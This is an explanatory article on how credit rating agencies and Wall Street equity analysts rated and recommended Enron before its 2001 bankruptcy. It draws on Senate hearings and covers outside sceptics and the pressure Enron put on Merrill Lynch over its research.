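# Credit rating agencies and equity analysts in the Enron collapse

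## How bond ratings and share recommendations worked in 2001

Enron Corp., an American energy trading company, filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001, the largest US company to do so at that time. The three large credit rating agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, rated its debt a safe investment until four days before the filing. Of fifteen analysts at large brokerage firms who followed its shares, ten still advised buying on 8 November, the day Enron disclosed that it would have to correct more than four years of accounts. These details about the ratings and recommendations come from *Financial Oversight of Enron* (2002), a staff report of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs. Both the agencies and the analysts talked regularly with Enron's managers, and the agencies could ask for figures that the company gave no one else.

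### Credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's letter grade for how likely a borrower is to repay its debt. John Moody published the first ones in 1909, for railroad bonds, when investors had few sources of information besides bankers and the financial press. S&P and Fitch use the same scale, and Moody's uses a close variant. A plus or minus (at Moody's, a 1, 2 or 3) shows where a rating falls within a letter grade, and each step is called a notch.

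| S&P and Fitch | Moody's | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| AAA, AA, A | Aaa, Aa, A | Investment grade: good to highest credit quality |
| BBB+, BBB, BBB- | Baa1, Baa2, Baa3 | Investment grade: adequate ability to pay, which a worse economy may weaken |
| BB, B | Ba, B | Junk: able to pay at present, but vulnerable if conditions turn bad |
| CCC, CC, C, D | Caa, Ca, C | Junk: weak already, with a significant likelihood of some default |

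The most important distinction was between investment-grade debt, rated BBB- (Baa3 at Moody's) or higher, and junk, rated anything lower. In March 2000 all three agencies rated Enron BBB+ or the Moody's equivalent, so a three-notch downgrade would have turned its debt into junk.

Ratings rank borrowers by risk, and they had ranked them well. Fewer than one percent of AAA bonds defaulted over ten years or more, against about 20 percent of BB bonds, 35 percent of B bonds and 55 percent of CCC bonds over fifteen years. The agencies cited that record after Enron collapsed. It supports their method in general but is a weak defence of their Enron ratings. John Diaz of Moody's more or less conceded this at the hearing printed as the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Rating the Raters* (2002), where he said the market does not expect a very large issuer of investment-grade bonds to default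 very shortly after holding such a rating.

Each agency assigned a company to one primary analyst, who typically worked with a junior colleague and might cover 10 to 30 companies. Ralph Pellecchia, Fitch's lead analyst on Enron, covered 14. The analyst read the company's filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, followed the press, visited the company and talked to its management. The analyst mainly needed to establish how comfortably the cash the business generated would cover what it owed. The agencies also asked companies for information the public did not have: forecasts of cash flow, a breakdown of cash flow by line of business, and all significant liabilities, including those off the balance sheet. They could not compel companies to answer, and they relied on the companies' auditors for the accuracy of the accounts.

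The primary analyst then proposed a rating to a credit committee of four to twelve people (at Fitch, at least five with a vote), which voted on it. The agencies kept the deliberations and the members' names confidential. They generally told the company about a new or changed rating before publishing it, and the company could appeal. An appeal took a day or two, and S&P told the Senate staff that it rarely changed a rating on appeal. A committee reviewed each rating perhaps once a year or every eighteen months. Between meetings, an analyst could put a company on a watch list (S&P's was called CreditWatch) to signal that a change was likely.

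A rating committee is a sensible check on one analyst's enthusiasm, but it probably protects less well against bad information, because its members start from the primary analyst's analysis. S&P also testified that analysts' pay did not depend at all on how the companies they rated performed.

### Fees and legal standing

Until the late 1960s the agencies sold their ratings to investors. The photocopier made that unprofitable, and from about 1970 they charged the borrowers instead. By 2001 the typical price for rating a simple bond issue was 2 or 3 basis points (hundredths of one percent), so a company borrowing $500 million would pay $100,000 to $150,000. Very active borrowers could pay an annual fee. Moody's, the only one of the three agencies that published its own accounts, had revenue of $797 million in 2001 and a profit of $212 million. Some critics thought that taking money from the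 companies under review created a conflict of interest, but the Senate staff doubted that it had much influence, since borrowers had few other agencies to turn to.

Bond issuers had few alternatives to the established rating agencies because of a 1975 SEC rule on how much capital brokerage firms must hold. The SEC introduced it after the Penn Central railroad defaulted in 1970 on bonds that no agency had rated, and investment firms lost heavily. When a brokerage firm added up its assets, it now had to mark down junk bonds by more than investment-grade ones, using grades from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization", or NRSRO. The SEC never defined the term. Its staff granted the status by letter, and by 2002 seven firms had received it, four of which had since merged into Fitch.

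The label spread well beyond brokerage. The Senate staff counted at least eight federal statutes, 47 federal regulations and over 100 state laws and regulations that used NRSRO ratings as a benchmark. Most concerned banks, securities firms, insurers and public funds, though one set a condition for federal funding of highway projects. Ratings appeal to legislators because a state that wants to keep its pension fund out of risky bonds can write "investment grade" into the law instead of measuring the risk itself.

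Private contracts also used ratings. A rating trigger is a clause that makes a debt payable, or adds obligations such as a higher interest rate, when the borrower's rating falls to a stated level. Several of Enron's contracts contained rating triggers.

A rating was an opinion, but a downgrade to junk barred some investors from buying a company's bonds and could make its debts due immediately, whether or not anyone agreed with the agency's reasoning. Institutions held about 95 percent of corporate bonds and employed their own analysts to value them, so the Senate staff concluded that the market used ratings more as benchmarks than as information. Supervision of the agencies was light. In 1997 the SEC proposed a formal procedure for granting and withdrawing NRSRO status, but it never completed it, and one of its rules shielded the agencies from negligence claims over ratings in securities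 offerings.

### The exemption from Regulation FD

The agencies also had privileged access to information. Regulation FD, for "fair disclosure", took effect in October 2000. The SEC release that introduced it, *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), described companies that had given early warning of their earnings to chosen analysts or large investors, who could then trade before the public knew. Under the rule, a company that intentionally gave material non-public information to brokers, fund managers or shareholders likely to trade on it had to release it to the public at the same time. If the disclosure was unintentional, the company had to make the information public promptly.

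The rule covered analysts at brokerage firms. Part of the SEC's reasoning was that managers could use information to reward analysts who wrote favourably, and withhold it from those who did not.

Rating agencies asked the SEC to exempt them from Regulation FD, and it did. The exemption, which the SEC ended in *Removal From Regulation FD of the Exemption for Credit Rating Agencies* (2010), let a company give material non-public information to an agency that published its ratings without also disclosing it to the public. During Enron's last year, a rating agency could therefore ask how much the trading business earned and lawfully receive an answer that Enron could not have given to a share analyst alone.

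Some share analysts were reassured by this. Senator Joseph Lieberman, who chaired the committee, recalled one who had defended his "buy" recommendation partly by citing the rating agencies' confidence in Enron, because they had inside information about its liabilities and he did not. An error by the agencies could therefore lead to errors in share recommendations.

### Share recommendations

A sell-side analyst works for a brokerage or investment bank and publishes share recommendations for its clients. All fifteen analysts in the Senate's count were sell-side analysts. Buy-side analysts advise the managers of mutual funds, hedge funds and other large pools of money on what to buy or sell. Independent analysts work outside investment banking, and some sell their research by subscription at prices that few besides institutions can afford.

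A sell-side report usually described the company's business and its place in the industry, and gave a recommendation. It might also include a target share price and an earnings forecast. The analyst's firm sent the full report to its clients. Everyone else saw only the headline figures, on financial websites and cable television, where analysts were frequent guests.

Brokerage firms used the same recommendation terms to mean different things. At Lehman Brothers, the top grade was "strong buy", which meant the firm expected the share to beat the market by 15 percent over the next year. J.P. Morgan's top grade was "buy", and its lower "long-term buy" meant it expected the share to keep its value or grow by 10 percent over the year. Salomon Smith Barney's top grade was also "buy". Its equivalent of "hold" was "neutral", two levels down, which meant it expected a steady price for twelve months.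 At some other firms, "buy" was only the third-best grade. Any count of "buy" recommendations across Wall Street, including the Senate's, therefore combines different forecasts.

In 2001 about two-thirds of sell-side recommendations were buys, about a third were holds, and less than two percent were sells. At the hearing published as the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *The Watchdogs Didn't Bark* (2002), Lieberman showed a chart of the average recommendation on S&P 500 companies. The average stayed at "buy" for two years while the index fell from about 1,500 to about 1,100. A professional who knew the pattern could treat "hold" as a warning, but a private investor who took the words at face value would have had no reason to.

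Research earned the firm no income of its own. The firm paid for it with income from commissions on share trading and, above all, from investment banking, which included arranging share and bond issues and advising on mergers. David Becker, then the SEC's general counsel, said in August 2001 that brokers employ analysts "because they help sell securities". Analysts who had covered Enron told the committee that their bonuses came from a pool that depended on the whole firm's profits, including those from investment banking, but they denied that this had influenced their advice.

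A rating and a recommendation can also fail at different times, because a rating concerns whether lenders will be repaid and a recommendation concerns where the share price will go. Enron's shares peaked at $90.75 in August 2000, touched $84 on the first trading day of 2001 and closed at about $25 at the end of September. A buyer at the January price had lost 70 percent by then, but Enron was still paying its debts, so its BBB+ rating had not yet failed by the test of repayment. Even a solvent company's shares can be a bad purchase if the price is too high, while its bondholders are still repaid. By their own definitions, the analysts who kept saying "buy" were wrong for most of 2001. The raters' mistake became apparent only in the last weeks, although its causes were years old.

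### Enron and the events of autumn 2001

Only months before its bankruptcy, Enron was widely regarded as one of the most innovative and best managed businesses in the United States (Congressional Research Service, 2002). Its most profitable operation was energy trading, which consists largely of promises to deliver or pay later. Counterparties, the firms on the other side of these contracts, accept such promises only from a company they expect to remain solvent, and they usually took an investment-grade rating as evidence of that. Without the rating, counterparties could demand collateral or stop trading with Enron, and Enron would struggle to borrow the cash it needed for trading. The Senate staff judged the business "absolutely dependent" on the stability that the rating provided. Enron consistently lobbied the agencies for a higher rating but never got one.

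Enron also dealt with off-balance-sheet entities, which were partnerships and trusts whose debts did not appear in its accounts. Its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran some of them. He was the general partner of one called LJM2, so he had an interest on both sides when it did business with Enron. Such deals between a company and its insiders, known as related-party transactions, could improve Enron's reported earnings and hide losses and debt. Enron mentioned them in a footnote in its filings, but even the rating agencies' analysts could not fully understand it.

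Most of this became public within seven weeks:

- 16 October 2001: Enron reports a third-quarter loss of $618 million and a $1.2 billion reduction in shareholders' equity.
- 17 October: The *Wall Street Journal* reports on the partnerships that Fastow ran.
- 22 October: Enron reveals that the SEC is making inquiries. The shares fall 20 percent that day, to $20.65. On 31 October Enron announces that the inquiry has become a formal investigation.
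- 24 October: Fastow leaves his post. The shares close at $16.41.
- 8 November: Enron discloses that it will restate its accounts for more than four years, removing about $500 million, or roughly 20 percent, of the earnings it had reported for the period. The shares stand at $8.41.
- 9 November: Enron announces a merger with Dynegy, a competitor. The agreement includes $1.5 billion in cash for Enron.
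- 19 November: Enron's quarterly report discloses that a downgrade has triggered a demand for $690 million.
- 28 November: The merger fails, and all three agencies cut Enron to junk. The shares close at 36 cents the next day.
- 2 December: Enron files for bankruptcy.

The staff report of October 2002 remains the main source on how the analysts and raters behaved during these months. The staff acknowledged in a footnote that they had examined the SEC's dealings with Enron in depth but had produced only "a broad summary" on the analysts and agencies, drawn from two hearings, the staff interviews that preceded them and other public sources. The committee still sent the report to the SEC's chairman and asked him to respond. In its covering letter, the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs (2002) repeated the staff's verdict that the analysts had too many conflicts of interest and the raters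 had shown a "lack of diligence".

Those are conclusions about motive and effort, and a broad summary is weak evidence for them. The evidence for what a rater asked Enron, or what an analyst privately believed, is mostly that person's own account, given in early 2002 by people with every reason to present themselves as deceived. The published record (press releases, research notes and the dates of rating changes) is much more reliable. So are admissions that embarrassed the witnesses, such as S&P's admission that its analysts had not read Enron's proxy statements. These yearly filings to shareholders described the dealings with Fastow's partnership more plainly than the annual report did.

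## Fifteen Wall Street analysts and the outsiders who read the same filings

The best evidence of what the analysts advised is a chart that Thomson Financial, a data company, supplied for the Senate hearing of 27 February 2002. It tracks fifteen brokerage firms, the largest that covered Enron though not the only ones. The staff of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs took these counts from it:

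| Date (2001) | News about Enron | Firms at "buy" or "strong buy" | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | A week before chief executive Jeffrey Skilling resigns | 13 | – |
| 17 October | Loss reported the day before; first article on Fastow's partnerships | 15 | – |
| 24 October | Fastow leaves his post | 12 | $16.41 |
| 31 October | SEC inquiry becomes a formal investigation | 10 | $13.90 |
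| 8 November | Enron discloses the restatement | 10 | $8.41 |
| 28 November | Merger fails; debt cut to junk | 4 | $0.36 (29 November) |

The staff gave no share price for 7 August or 17 October. Enron had traded near $60 in early May, and the 20 percent fall on 22 October implies a price of about $26 the trading day before.

Two more firms recommended Enron in mid-October than in early August, even though Skilling suddenly resigned in between. The lower share price could explain the increase. An analyst who thinks a share is worth $50 will like it better at $30 than at $45, as long as nothing has changed that estimate. Anatol Feygin of J.P. Morgan gave this reasoning at the hearing, where he said he had thought the price more than reflected the bad news. The reasoning fails when sellers know something the analyst does not.

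On 8 November, the day Enron disclosed the restatement, ten of the fifteen analysts rated it a buy. Roughly two-thirds of all sell-side recommendations in 2001 were also buys, so these analysts recommended Enron about as favorably as analysts recommended the average American company. The lack of "sell" ratings before late October is uninformative, because sells were so rare across Wall Street that a group of fifteen analysts would usually have issued none.

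On the day of the bankruptcy, two firms rated Enron a sell, seven a hold and one a buy. The staff did not explain what had happened to the other five of the fifteen. One was J.P. Morgan, which had stopped covering Enron on 29 November, and the other four had probably stopped too. The one buy was almost certainly from Lehman Brothers, where nobody was free to change the rating by then.

### What four analysts wrote in October

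Four of the fifteen analysts testified in February 2002. Lieberman said his staff had picked them because they were among the most prominent. As a group, they kept recommending the shares longer than most. Three of the four buy ratings still in place on 28 November were theirs, if J.P. Morgan's "long-term buy" counts as a buy. They are therefore a poor sample of the fifteen, but their reports show how an experienced analyst could read the October news and keep recommending the shares.

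Richard Gross of Lehman had covered energy companies for 27 years. After Enron announced its loss on 16 October, he urged investors to "rustle up a little courage and aggressively buy the stock". The following week Lehman complained that Enron's conference call had deteriorated into "an inadequate defense of the balance sheet", but reaffirmed its "strong buy" rating.

Then Lehman's bankers, who were advising Dynegy on the merger, asked Gross to help them. Brokerage firms separated their research and banking departments with rules known as the Chinese wall, and an analyst who crossed it and learned confidential facts had to stop commenting on the company. Gross's rating stayed frozen at "strong buy" from late October until Lehman dropped coverage on 7 December, five days after the bankruptcy. The restriction usefully prevents leaks, but throughout November it left Lehman's clients with a recommendation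 that Gross could not defend or withdraw.

Feygin downgraded Enron from "buy" to "long-term buy" on 24 October and wrote that investors had good reason to hesitate. The next day he wrote that he had "full faith in the propriety of Fastow's involvement" with the off-balance-sheet entities. He told the senators that "long-term buy" did not mean the shares were a good investment in the near term, although J.P. Morgan's definition of the rating said the price would at least hold. When Enron disclosed the restatement, Feygin kept the rating because the correction barely affected the first three quarters of 2001.

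Raymond Niles of Salomon Smith Barney was the quickest of the four. On 19 October he published two notes that raised concerns about Enron's off-balance-sheet financing and the possibility of further write-offs. On 25 October he changed his rating from "buy, high risk" to "buy, speculative" and estimated a 10 to 15 percent chance that doubts about Enron's finances would begin to damage its trading business. The next day, with the shares at $15.40, he cut the rating to "neutral". He deserves some credit for quantifying the risk, although he had to abandon his estimate within a day. On 14 November he expected the merger to lift the share price, and Salomon still rated Enron the equivalent of a hold after it went bankrupt.

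Curt Launer of Credit Suisse First Boston (CSFB) was the slowest. CNN's *Enron Also Managed To Deceive Analysts* (2002) opened with the fact that he was still recommending the shares five days before the bankruptcy. His reports contain a series of specific statements that turned out to be wrong:

- On 10 September he wrote that there was "no truth" to rumours that Enron might have to restate its earnings.
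- On 19 October he wrote that Enron had fully disclosed the LJM partnerships, and that its board, auditors and lawyers had scrutinised them properly.
- On 29 October he repeated that he expected no restatement. Enron had just drawn $3 billion from its banks and used up its credit lines, but he thought its credit ratings and balance sheet were unlikely to get much worse.

The restatement came ten days after the last of these. Launer lowered his rating from "strong buy" to "hold" on 29 November, when the shares closed at 36 cents.

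### The defence that Enron had lied

All four gave the senators much the same explanation, that they worked from public information, that Enron's was false, and that an analyst has no power to audit a company. CNN Money (2002) paraphrased this as "Don't blame us. We're not the ones cooking the books." Niles called certified accounts the bedrock of his work and said he had assumed Enron's were accurate.

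Launer had the most detailed complaints. In January 1998 he and more than 100 other analysts toured the trading floor of Enron's retail energy business, and he was impressed. Press reports later alleged that Enron had staged the activity for the visitors, which Skilling and other executives denied. Even if the allegation is true, a tour in 1998 is a weak reason for a strong buy rating in late 2001. His other example, a conference call on 15 August 2001, just after Skilling resigned, is more relevant. Launer asked Skilling directly whether Enron had more financial disclosures to make, and Skilling answered that there was nothing to disclose and that the company was in great shape.

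Senator Carl Levin, who was attacking the banks, supplied better evidence for the analysts than they had brought themselves. He cited the Powers Report, an investigation for Enron's own board, which found some evidence that Enron employees had made unwritten promises to protect the LJM partnerships against losses in three deals. If Enron sells an asset to a partnership and secretly promises to cover the loss, it has kept the risk that it claims to have sold. No reader of the accounts could have found that promise. Feygin, Launer and Niles all said that it would have changed their assessment of Enron. (Their three banks had invested in LJM, so colleagues on the other side of the wall may have known.)

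Launer also pointed to investors with far more at stake than an analyst. Dynegy had offered $8.5 billion of its own shares for Enron, and the oil company ChevronTexaco was willing to put in $2.5 billion in cash. This is a fair point about November, when the analysts were not alone in thinking that Enron could survive. It has little bearing on the spring, because Dynegy made its offer when the shares cost less than $9, and nobody was proposing to buy the company at $60.

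Senator Robert Torricelli sided with the analysts more plainly than anyone else on the committee. He read out the figures that Skilling and the chairman, Kenneth Lay, had given analysts in August, which showed second-quarter net income up 40 percent, earnings per share up about 32 percent and deliveries up 60 percent. Torricelli said that if he had heard those figures, he would not have told people to sell either.

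But those figures were less reassuring than they sounded, because if deliveries rise by 60 percent and net income by 40 percent, profit per unit delivered falls by about an eighth. This estimate is rough because some of Enron's income came from other businesses. Still, an outside research firm had listed shrinking profit per trade first in its case against Enron three months earlier.

### The readers who disagreed

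Jonathan Weil, a reporter for the *Wall Street Journal*, raised the earliest public doubt. In the paper's Texas edition of 20 September 2000, he asked whether energy traders' profits were real, given how much of them had not arrived in cash. His question concerned mark-to-market accounting, which the SEC had allowed Enron to use for certain energy contracts since 1992. Under this method, a company revalues a contract as market prices change and counts the change in value as profit or loss before the money comes in. A contract that runs for many years may have no market price, so the company relies on its own estimate, and an optimistic estimate raises its reported profit.

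James Chanos, who ran the New York investment firm Kynikos Associates, read Weil's article and began to study Enron. He noticed that the company earned little on its capital, that its executives were selling large amounts of their shares, and that its accounts were very hard to follow. In November 2000 he began to sell Enron short, which meant borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less.

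Early in 2001 Chanos met Launer and Niles and asked them why they remained so positive. He later told a House committee that they saw some of the same troubling signs but shrugged and passed on management's glib answers. He recalled one of them calling Enron "a 'trust me' story". At the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs hearing, Launer and Niles confirmed that they had met him, but neither said that he had been worried at the time. The quotation therefore comes only from Chanos, who had made money by being right about Enron.

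Bethany McLean's article in *Fortune* on 5 March 2001 is stronger evidence here, because she got analysts on the record before anything had gone wrong. She asked why a company with nearly impenetrable accounts should trade at such a high multiple of its earnings. Three bullish Wall Street professionals, at J.P. Morgan, Goldman Sachs and Bear Stearns, admitted to her that they could not work out how Enron made its money. Enron answered that the business was too complicated to explain and that the details were a trade secret, like the recipe for Coca-Cola. McLean warned that the combination of high expectations and opaque accounts raised the chance of "a nasty surprise".

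The fullest case against Enron's shares came from the Off Wall Street Consulting Group, an independent research firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, run by Mark Roberts. On 6 May 2001, when they traded near $60, the firm told its clients to sell and valued the shares at $30.

Off Wall Street's argument began with trading. A trader earns the difference between the price it pays and the price it charges. That difference narrows as more firms compete to trade gas and electricity, and customers pay less for protection against price swings when prices are steadier. Off Wall Street found that both things were happening. Enron's trading revenue was growing while its trading profit shrank, and the firm expected margins to keep falling. Feygin, by contrast, told the senators that the growth in Enron's revenue, from $40 billion to $101 billion in 2000, was a reason for his "buy" rating.

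Off Wall Street then looked at return on capital, the profit a company earns relative to the money invested in it, and Enron's was too low. This measure shows how good a company's investments are better than earnings growth does, because a company can report growing earnings for years simply by investing more money.

The report next examined the recent growth in earnings and found that Enron relied heavily on related-party transactions, including some with an entity headed by Fastow. In one quarter, Enron had sold dark fibre (optical cable not yet in use) to a related party, which added 4 cents a share to its earnings. Enron always beat the analysts' forecasts by at least a penny, and investors had come to expect it. According to Off Wall Street, Enron would not have beaten that quarter's forecast without the 4 cents. It correctly concluded that Enron was increasingly turning to its own insiders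 for profits as ordinary profits became harder to find.

In another report on 15 August, the firm pointed out that Enron was now selling assets and counting the proceeds as income in its trading division. Enron refused to reveal how much of the division's profit came from these sales. Because trading profits can recur but an asset can be sold only once, nobody outside Enron could tell what the division would earn next without that breakdown.

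Small investment newsletters were negative too. *Forbes*'s website found that six of the eight that followed Enron had advised selling before November 2001, three of them as early as March or April. None of the fifteen brokerage firms rated Enron a sell until 24 October.

Howard Schilit, an accountant whose firm sold investors warnings about companies' accounts, testified alongside the four analysts. He had never covered Enron, but he spent an hour the night before the hearing with its filings from March 2000 onward. He arrived with three pages of warning signs and said that an analyst who saw none could not have read the same filings. In one quarter, $264 million of a $338 million profit had come from unconsolidated affiliates, companies that Enron partly owned but left off its own balance sheet. The report for June 2001 showed a profit of about $1 billion but an operating cash outflow of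 $1.1 billion.

Schilit knew that Enron had collapsed when he spent an hour reading its filings, which made the problems much easier to find. But the figures were there for anyone to read before the collapse, and comparing profit with cash is about the most basic check there is. He conceded to the analysts that the filings contained no clue to the number of partnerships, and said he was astounded to learn that there were about 3,500.

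### Launer's answer to Off Wall Street

Sell-side analysts had heard outsiders' criticism of Enron. Launer testified that he never used other people's research, but that clients had told him about Off Wall Street's objections. He found the objections "relatively easy to answer" and gave the committee his answers.

Launer's main disagreement with Off Wall Street concerned the multiple, the number of dollars investors will pay for each dollar of annual earnings. Off Wall Street treated Enron as a trading firm, and trading firms sell for low multiples because their profits are erratic. Launer thought Enron was closer to a utility, which would justify a higher multiple, because it needed a great deal of capital, competitors could not enter easily, and its customers had to have gas and power. The disagreement was genuine and large. An investor who accepted every figure Enron had published could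 still lower the value of a share from $60 to $30 by halving the multiple.

Launer replied that Enron's return on capital was low because it was investing in new businesses that nobody expected to earn anything for two or three years. This was a reasonable explanation, but any company with bad investments could give it, and investors could not check it until those years had passed. He defended the dark fibre sales by saying that Enron had disclosed them and that other companies made them too. That answers a charge of concealment, but Off Wall Street's point was that investors should not pay a high multiple for such profits.

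Launer's answer on related-party transactions is his weakest. He said disclosure was incomplete, "as we now know". But the sceptics had complained about incomplete disclosure at the time, and Launer had assured his clients on 19 October that the LJM partnerships were fully disclosed. He did not need to know what Enron was hiding to notice that its explanation could not be understood. Another analyst saw a problem with the deals in May 2001, when a reporter for TheStreet.com showed him the Off Wall Street report. He liked Enron and thought Off Wall Street misunderstood energy markets, but he called the related-party deals "just inappropriate".

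### An overpriced share or a fraud

Neither Off Wall Street nor Chanos had uncovered the fraud. Scott Budde of the pension manager TIAA-CREF told Senate staff that stock analysts look for signs that a share is overpriced, which may or may not also be signs of fraud. A low return on capital, for example, is usually not a sign of fraud.

In May, Off Wall Street valued Enron at $30 a share, which implied that the company would stay in business. By the end of September the price had fallen to about $25, so an investor relying only on the May report would have had a case for buying. Weil came closest to the actual deception, because he questioned whether the profits existed. Off Wall Street was right about why Enron used related parties, but neither it nor McLean, who warned of a nasty surprise, forecast bankruptcy.

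This is only a partial defense of the analysts. A "buy" rating can be bad advice even when the company is honest, and Enron's shares had lost almost three-quarters of their peak value by the end of September, before the October disclosures. When Senator Robert Bennett asked the panel what had caused the fall, Gross answered that it was mainly the bursting of the bubble in broadband, a business Enron had entered. Feygin agreed and added that enthusiasm for energy shares had risen and faded over roughly the same period.

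If the outsiders were right, the analysts' defence that Enron had deceived them applies only to the last part of their clients' losses. The analysts could have suspected that Enron's broadband business was overpriced without knowing about any secret guarantee.

The restatement gives a rough idea of how much the false accounts could have misled someone valuing the shares. It removed 20 percent of earnings, so at the same multiple a $60 share would be worth $48, still well above $30. This calculation understates the harm, because investors who discover that a company has invented some of its profits will also pay a lower multiple for the rest. But it suggests that an analyst with honest accounts and the same enthusiasm for Enron's business would still have overvalued the shares by a wide margin.

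### How hindsight picks its winners

Launer told the committee that people now had the benefit of hindsight, which he had never had. Lieberman accepted this in principle. He did not expect analysts to be "fortune tellers", according to *Lieberman Questions Wall Street Analysts*, a press release on the hearing from the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs.

The objection is serious. Senators heard about Off Wall Street and Chanos because Enron collapsed, and they would have had little reason to hold hearings on companies that sceptics criticised but that went on to prosper. Judging the sceptics' skill would require a list of all the companies they criticised in 2000 and 2001 and what became of each, which the staff report does not contain. The Nasdaq index, which holds many technology companies, also fell from 5,100 to 1,700 by Gross's figures, so someone who had called every fashionable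 share overpriced would have looked right about most of them.

The *Forbes* count avoids only part of this problem. It includes the two newsletters, out of eight, that did not advise selling. But *Forbes* published the count on 7 December 2001, five days after the bankruptcy, and nobody would have counted newsletters' opinions of Enron if the company had survived.

Bennett, a former chief executive of public companies, thought that much of what looked like corruption could be honest error. He had watched hard-nosed analysts examine a company, fall in love with it and keep recommending it as it declined, sometimes losing large sums of their own firms' money. He compared them to hostages who come to side with their captors. An analyst willing to lose his own firm's money is presumably sincere, but the Enron analysts' testimony cannot establish whether bankers' fees helped to keep them sincere.

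Other investors also misread Enron. Its shares closed 2 percent higher on 16 October, the day it announced its third-quarter loss. People who paid $8.41 a share on 8 November thought the company had at least a decent chance of surviving. Bennett suggested that the long fall in the price had been a warning, and quoted an old rule that a trend continues until it is over. Investors can't use that rule at the time, because nobody knows when a trend is over. Senator Fred Thompson pointed out that some very rich investors have done well by ignoring falling prices.

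It is fairest to judge the analysts by what they did with the information they had, rather than by whether they turned out to be right. By March 2001 some of the professionals recommending Enron had told a magazine that they could not explain its profits. By May, Launer knew Off Wall Street's arguments. An analyst in that position could still honestly have thought the shares cheap, but should have told clients how much that opinion depended on trusting management. Niles did attach "high risk" to his "buy", but he testified that the label referred to Enron's being first into new markets, so it did not give clients the warning they needed about the accounts.

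### What the sceptics had to gain

Chanos, like the banks, had a financial interest in what investors thought of Enron. He had sold the shares short, so he profited when the price fell and had a reason to share his doubts with anyone who might sell. Someone who borrowed a share and sold it at $75 in November 2000 could have bought it back for $25 at the end of September 2001 and kept $50, less costs. Short sellers can also profit by spreading false rumours to push a price down, so investors are right to be wary of them.

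Short sellers and sell-side analysts differ mainly in what they lose when they are wrong. A short seller who sold Enron at $75 would have lost $45 a share if it had gone to $120, and there is no limit to how high a price can go. A sell-side analyst loses some reputation when a stock he rated "buy" falls by half. Enron stayed between $70 and $80 for about four months after Chanos placed his bet, and he had no gain to show until March. Someone who keeps such a position open for months probably believes in it, but his sincerity is far from proof that he is right, as Bennett's stories about the other side of the market show.

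Schilit had a financial interest, too. He told the senators that research should be a separate business that customers pay for directly, which was how his own firm operated. Off Wall Street also depended on income from research, and clients have little reason to pay a small firm that agrees with fifteen large ones.

Chanos's interest is a reason to doubt his account of a private meeting in which he comes off well, but it matters little where other people can check his argument. Any reader could find the dark fibre sale and the gap between profit and cash in Enron's filings, and could calculate the return on capital from the annual report.

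### The analysts who moved first

By 24 October, analysts no longer needed hindsight to see that Enron was in trouble. Fastow had gone, the SEC was asking questions, and Enron's managers had failed to explain the balance sheet on a conference call that even Lehman found inadequate. That day Carol Coale of Prudential became the first Wall Street analyst to downgrade Enron to a sell. She said it was very hard to recommend an investment "when management does not disclose the facts".

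Coale is a better comparison for the four witnesses than any of the outsiders. She was a sell-side analyst at a large brokerage firm with no short position to profit from, and Regulation FD kept private information from her as it did from them. She had not foreseen the collapse any better than they had, since all fifteen firms, including hers, had rated Enron a buy a week earlier. But she treated the missing facts as a reason to stop recommending the shares. Five days later, Launer wrote his note saying that he expected no restatement.

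Charles Hill, director of research at Thomson Financial's First Call, offered the committee one possible explanation. He counted sixteen analysts who covered Enron, one more than the chart shows. Only four held the chartered financial analyst qualification, which has its own exams and code of ethics. The two analysts who cut their ratings soonest and furthest were one of these charterholders and a candidate for the qualification. Training may have helped, but two people are too few to show it, and at least two of the other three charterholders must have been slower.

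## Merrill Lynch's Enron analyst and the pressure to recommend buying

The four analysts who testified in February 2002 denied that their banks' business with Enron had influenced them. In July, another set of Senate hearings examined Merrill Lynch, one of the fifteen firms. Its internal documents showed how Enron could put pressure on a bank whose analyst would not recommend Enron's shares.

### The bankers' memo of April 1998

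John Olson covered Enron for Merrill in 1998 and rated it neutral. When Enron was preparing to sell $750 million of new shares, it left Merrill out of the group of banks that would handle the sale and split the fees. Two Merrill bankers, whom CNN/Money (2002) named as Rick Gordon and Schuyler Tilney, complained to the firm's president, Herbert Allison, in a memo that The Irish Times' *Merrill Lynch replaced analyst sceptical of Enron* dated to 18 April. They wrote that Enron's decision "was based solely on the research issue" and that Enron wanted Merrill to know how "viscerally" its managers felt about the firm's research. All of Enron's chosen banks rated its shares a buy.

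Allison telephoned Kenneth Lay, and Enron let Merrill join the offering in May as a co-manager. Senator Susan Collins said in hearings of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, printed as *The Role of the Financial Institutions in Enron's Collapse* (2002), that Merrill executives then kept Enron's chief financial officer informed about Olson's work. At least three times, they sent him Olson's internal list of the clients he had called to promote the offering. Enron could therefore check how hard Olson, who rated its stock neutral, was working to sell its shares.

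Olson left Merrill in August 1998, and his successor, Donato Eassey, soon raised the rating. According to a press report republished by Global Policy Forum, Tilney, who was married to a senior Enron executive, wrote to Allison on 15 January 1999 that Enron's "animosity" over research had "dissipated" and that Enron had given Merrill new business. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the hearings, said a memo that month thanked Allison for calling Lay and projected about $45 million in further fees.

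These documents are good evidence that Enron used its business to punish Merrill for a rating, and that Merrill's bankers took the problem to the firm's top executives. They are weaker evidence about why Olson left, because none of them contains an order to remove him. Olson can't settle the question either. He learned how much he had angered Merrill's executives only when the Senate released the memo four years after he left, according to a Newsweek interview republished as *Don't Brainwash Analysts*.

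### Merrill's account

Merrill sent Kelly Martin, a senior vice president who had not worked on the Enron transactions, to answer the senators' questions. Tilney and Robert Furst, who had managed the relationship with Enron, declined to testify because the Justice Department was investigating another deal they had worked on. Merrill dismissed Tilney in September, as the Los Angeles Times' *Merrill Fires 2 Senior Officials* reported.

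Martin confirmed the memo and the call to Enron but said Merrill had never compromised its research. He pointed out that Olson kept his neutral rating from at least July 1997 until he left. This speaks well of Olson but doesn't show whether Merrill wanted an analyst who would rate Enron differently.

His better argument was that the upgrade at Merrill is poor evidence that Eassey was doing the bankers a favour, because Olson, the sceptic Eassey replaced, gave Enron the same rating within a few months of him. Olson began covering Enron at his new firm in October 1998 with a rating of "accumulate", a milder form of "buy". Eassey also started at "accumulate".

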